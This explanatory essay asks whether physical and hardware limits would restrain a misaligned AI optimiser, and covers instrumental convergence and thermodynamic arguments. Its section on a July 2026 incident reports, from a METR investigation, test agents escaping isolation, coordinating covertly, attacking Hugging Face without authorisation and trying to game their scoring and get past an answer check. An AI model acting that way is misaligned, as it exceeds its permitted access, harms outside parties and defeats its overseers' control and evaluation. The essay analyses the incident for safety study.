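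One objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a very intelligent system would discover moral truths and act on them. Bostrom replies that it might lack whatever makes moral truths motivating, or have a desire that outweighs them. *No strong orthogonality from selection pressure* rejects a strong version of the thesis, but doesn't claim that intelligent systems are automatically safe. The thesis concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. How likely a real system is to have a dangerous goal depends on how developers train it, and can't be worked out from physics.

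Thermodynamic language also appears in arguments that AI is dangerous by default. In *The Second Law of Intelligence*, Fadli (2025) proposes that a system's "ethical entropy" rises unless people keep working to hold the system to its intended goals. The formula, −Σ p ln p over a list of possible goals, measures how widely probability spreads across them, so a system that is certain to pursue one harmful goal scores zero. Fadli offers the law as an analogy, and the second law of thermodynamics doesn't imply it. For example, a network stored on a disk can keep exactly the same parameters for years.

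### Whether heat would stop a runaway optimiser

A runaway optimiser keeps gathering resources for its goal regardless of what happens to people. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models mathematically when an agent would do this. The agent acts in several separate regions, and its goal doesn't depend on the state of one of them, where people might live. Suppose it can build solar panels there with energy it isn't using elsewhere, and the panels produce more energy than it takes to build them. Building them can't make the agent worse off, because its plans for the other regions still work, and the extra energy may help.

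In the model, the agent leaves the region alone only if its goal gives it a reason to or it gains more by trading than by taking. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real regions are not so neatly separated.

The strongest contrary claim is that thermodynamics would restrain such an optimiser. *The Substrate Veto* argues that "even a misaligned Superintelligence cannot optimize its utility function if its servers melt", because any machine or planet can shed heat only so fast, and an optimiser that produces heat faster than this damages its own hardware.

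The Earth's ability to shed heat does limit computation, but the limit is too high to protect people. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates about as much back into space. Radiation increases with the fourth power of temperature, so the planet would have to be about one degree warmer to radiate another 2 × 10¹⁵ watts. Feedbacks such as extra water vapour would raise that to roughly three degrees, about the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

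This much power is about a hundred times what humanity uses now. With chips from early 2025, it could run 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP per second, which matches the computing of 20 billion to 20 trillion brains by the earlier estimates. An optimiser could run at that level indefinitely without its waste heat melting anything.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same physics. They worry that unconstrained AI growth could heat the Earth until ecosystems collapse, although they give no figure for when this would happen. If the average temperature rose from 15 °C to 55 °C, people couldn't live outdoors, but chips that run at 90 °C could still release heat into the air and keep working. Zhu and Zhu point out that solar power adds little heat, because the sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway, so an optimiser that used it could grow further.

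A capable planner would also anticipate the limit. Omohundro (2007) argues that self-improving systems would have reasons to adopt better algorithms, data compression and reversible computing. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds new ways of using energy, such as solar and fusion power. A limit on heat would therefore encourage an optimiser to use energy more efficiently or move some of its machines off the planet, but it would not make the optimiser's goal any less harmful.

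*The Substrate Veto* suggests adding a penalty for overheating to the system's objective. The penalty might restrain the system, but a designer has to add it. *The Substrate Veto* acknowledges that its argument doesn't prove that the alignment problem is solved.

*A thermodynamic theory of intelligence*, a post on LessWrong, goes further and calls extreme optimisation thermodynamically impossible. It describes a system by a list of numbers. At each step, every number z changes to

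αz² + C − βz

where α is how efficiently the system turns resources into information, β is how fast it loses order, and C is input from outside. The post argues that a system decays when β is greater than α, and that extreme goals push β up faster.

The equation doesn't support this. If α is 1, β is 2 and C is 0, a value of 4 becomes 8, then 48, then 2,208, even though β is twice α. The post also defines α as information per unit of energy and β as entropy per unit of time, so the two have different units and can't be compared in size. The limitations listed in the post include that its predictions are untested and that measuring α and β in real AI systems is an unsolved problem.

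*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) uses limits on power, data transfer and memory to derive conditions under which capability can't become infinite by a fixed date. Exponential growth meets such a condition, but at a continuous rate of 100% a year, it would still increase capability a millionfold in 14 years.

### Advantage over people

To beat people at a task, a planner only has to plan better than they do, and its plans may still be far from perfect. A chess program running on a phone can beat the world champion, though it doesn't play perfectly. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that someone playing a much stronger program can't predict its next move but can predict who will win.

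Small advantages can add up. A planner with a 60% chance of winning each of 101 independent contests has about a 98% chance of winning more than half of them. Real contests are rarely independent, though, because people learn from their losses, join forces or refuse to compete.

Comparisons between brains and machines often start with speed and power. The table takes its figure of 1,000 watts for a GPU from Zhu and Zhu, and its figure for Kyber, NVIDIA's upcoming rack of AI chips, from Centrum.cz's *Nvidia Kyber navýší spotřebu racku na 75násobek aktuálního průměru*.

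| | Human brain | Machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | about 100 m/s at most | 2 × 10⁸ m/s in optical fibre | 2 million |
| Pulses or clock cycles per second | a few hundred | 3 × 10⁹ | about 10 million |
| Power of one GPU | 20 W | 1,000 W | 50 |
| Power of one Kyber rack | 20 W | 600,000 W | 30,000 |
| Power of Colossus 2 | 20 W | 1.246 × 10⁹ W | 62 million |

These ratios don't show how much better a machine can plan. A neuron combines thousands of inputs, while a processor may only add two numbers in one step, so running ten million times as many cycles per second doesn't mean thinking ten million times faster. The power figures show how much energy is available but not what the machine achieves with it. According to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, comparisons of efficiency mean little unless energy use is measured the same way for both systems.

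In 1996 the chess computer Deep Blue examined up to about 100 million positions per second, far more than any person could, and still lost its match against Kasparov. It won the following year with faster hardware and a better way of evaluating positions.

Together, people also have a lot of computing power. Eight billion brains use about 160 gigawatts, nearly 130 times as much as Colossus 2. A machine that can out-plan any one person may not be able to out-plan a large group that works together well.

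### The Hugging Face attack of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was running hacking exercises to test AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what happened.

OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. METR concludes that the main purpose of the attack seemed to be finding out how the scoring worked.

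The agents coordinated their efforts. One handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the group. Their written reasoning shows they joined the attack despite recognising that it went beyond their assigned tasks.

None of this required a computer close to the physical limits. Even if the agents had used a whole site like Colossus 2, with 10,000 tonnes of hardware, their computing speed would have been about 32 orders of magnitude below the energy limit for that mass. The agents didn't need fast signals to coordinate either. Each sent an average of about 12 messages or files per day, fewer than many office workers send by email.

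The agents didn't need to plan especially well. They spent much of their effort trying to get past a check on how they had obtained their answers, which METR believes OpenAI never implemented.

The evidence in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* has gaps. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. The records also missed a small part of the activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy criticises OpenAI for imposing such restrictive terms.

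One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot. The incident shows that AI agents can take coordinated, unauthorised action on today's hardware. But the agents were in a test that asked them to hack, so it doesn't show how often they would do this in ordinary use. Limits on speed, memory or heat can't explain why at least one agent judged the activity malicious and declined to take part while others went ahead.

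### Behaviour that the limits do rule out

Physical limits do constrain some behaviour:

- **Finding the key to a strong cipher by trying every key.** Quantum search would reduce the work for a 256-bit key to about 10³⁸ steps, which is still far beyond any machine that engineers know how to build.
- **Instant coordination between planets.** A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, so a machine on Earth can't get an answer from Mars in less than six minutes.
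- **Unlimited computing on a fixed supply of energy.** Reversible computing makes the supply last longer, but correcting errors gradually uses it up.

A planner can sometimes get what it wants in another way, such as by stealing the key. Copies of a planner on Earth and Mars could follow a plan agreed on in advance, without exchanging signals until something unexpected happened.

### Power, chips, memory and money

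Today's AI systems run into practical limits long before physical ones. In the United States, data centres' demand for power has grown by 19% a year since 2000 while the grid has grown by 2%, according to figures from the insurance broker Howden in TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*. Demand is growing about ten times as fast as supply, but the headline is misleading because data centres took only about 5% of grid capacity in 2025. At the same growth rates, their share would reach about 11% in 2030.

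Buildings are a constraint too. Centrum.cz reports that an average rack in an existing data centre draws about 8 kilowatts, compared with 120 for NVIDIA's Blackwell generation and 600 for Kyber. Most existing sites don't have the wiring or cooling for racks that draw this much power.

Memory chips are also scarce. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* reports projections that AI data centres will use about 70% of the world's supply of DRAM, the main type of working memory, in 2026. Three companies make about 90% of all DRAM. JP Morgan expects prices by the end of the year to be 400% higher than in 2024.

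AI chips need especially fast memory because they spend so much time waiting for data. Suppose a language model has 100 billion parameters of one byte each and runs on a chip that reads 8 terabytes per second. The chip has to read all the parameters once for each new token, which takes 12.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic for that token is about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, which takes 0.04 milliseconds at 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Serving many users at once helps, because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them.

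Companies can ease these limits by spending money. TechRadar reports that the AI developer Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in gas turbines to power new sites without waiting for the grid. The memory maker SK Hynix is building a $13 billion plant, but it won't open until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*. Chip designers can also reduce how much data a model has to move. But no investment can change the speed of light or the minimum heat released by erasing a bit at a given temperature.

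TechRadar expects the hardware shortages to ease by late 2027 or early 2028, while SK Hynix, which profits from high prices, expects demand to exceed supply until 2030. Howell (2026) warns in *Beyond the Memory Cycle* that the industry could instead end up with too much capacity. Forss (2026) also cautions in *The AI infrastructure paradox* that announced demand is a poor guide to lasting investment.

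Anyone who argues that AI will remain safe because chips or power are scarce should therefore state how long they expect the scarcity to last. If the argument depends on the memory shortage, even SK Hynix's forecast supports it only until about 2030.
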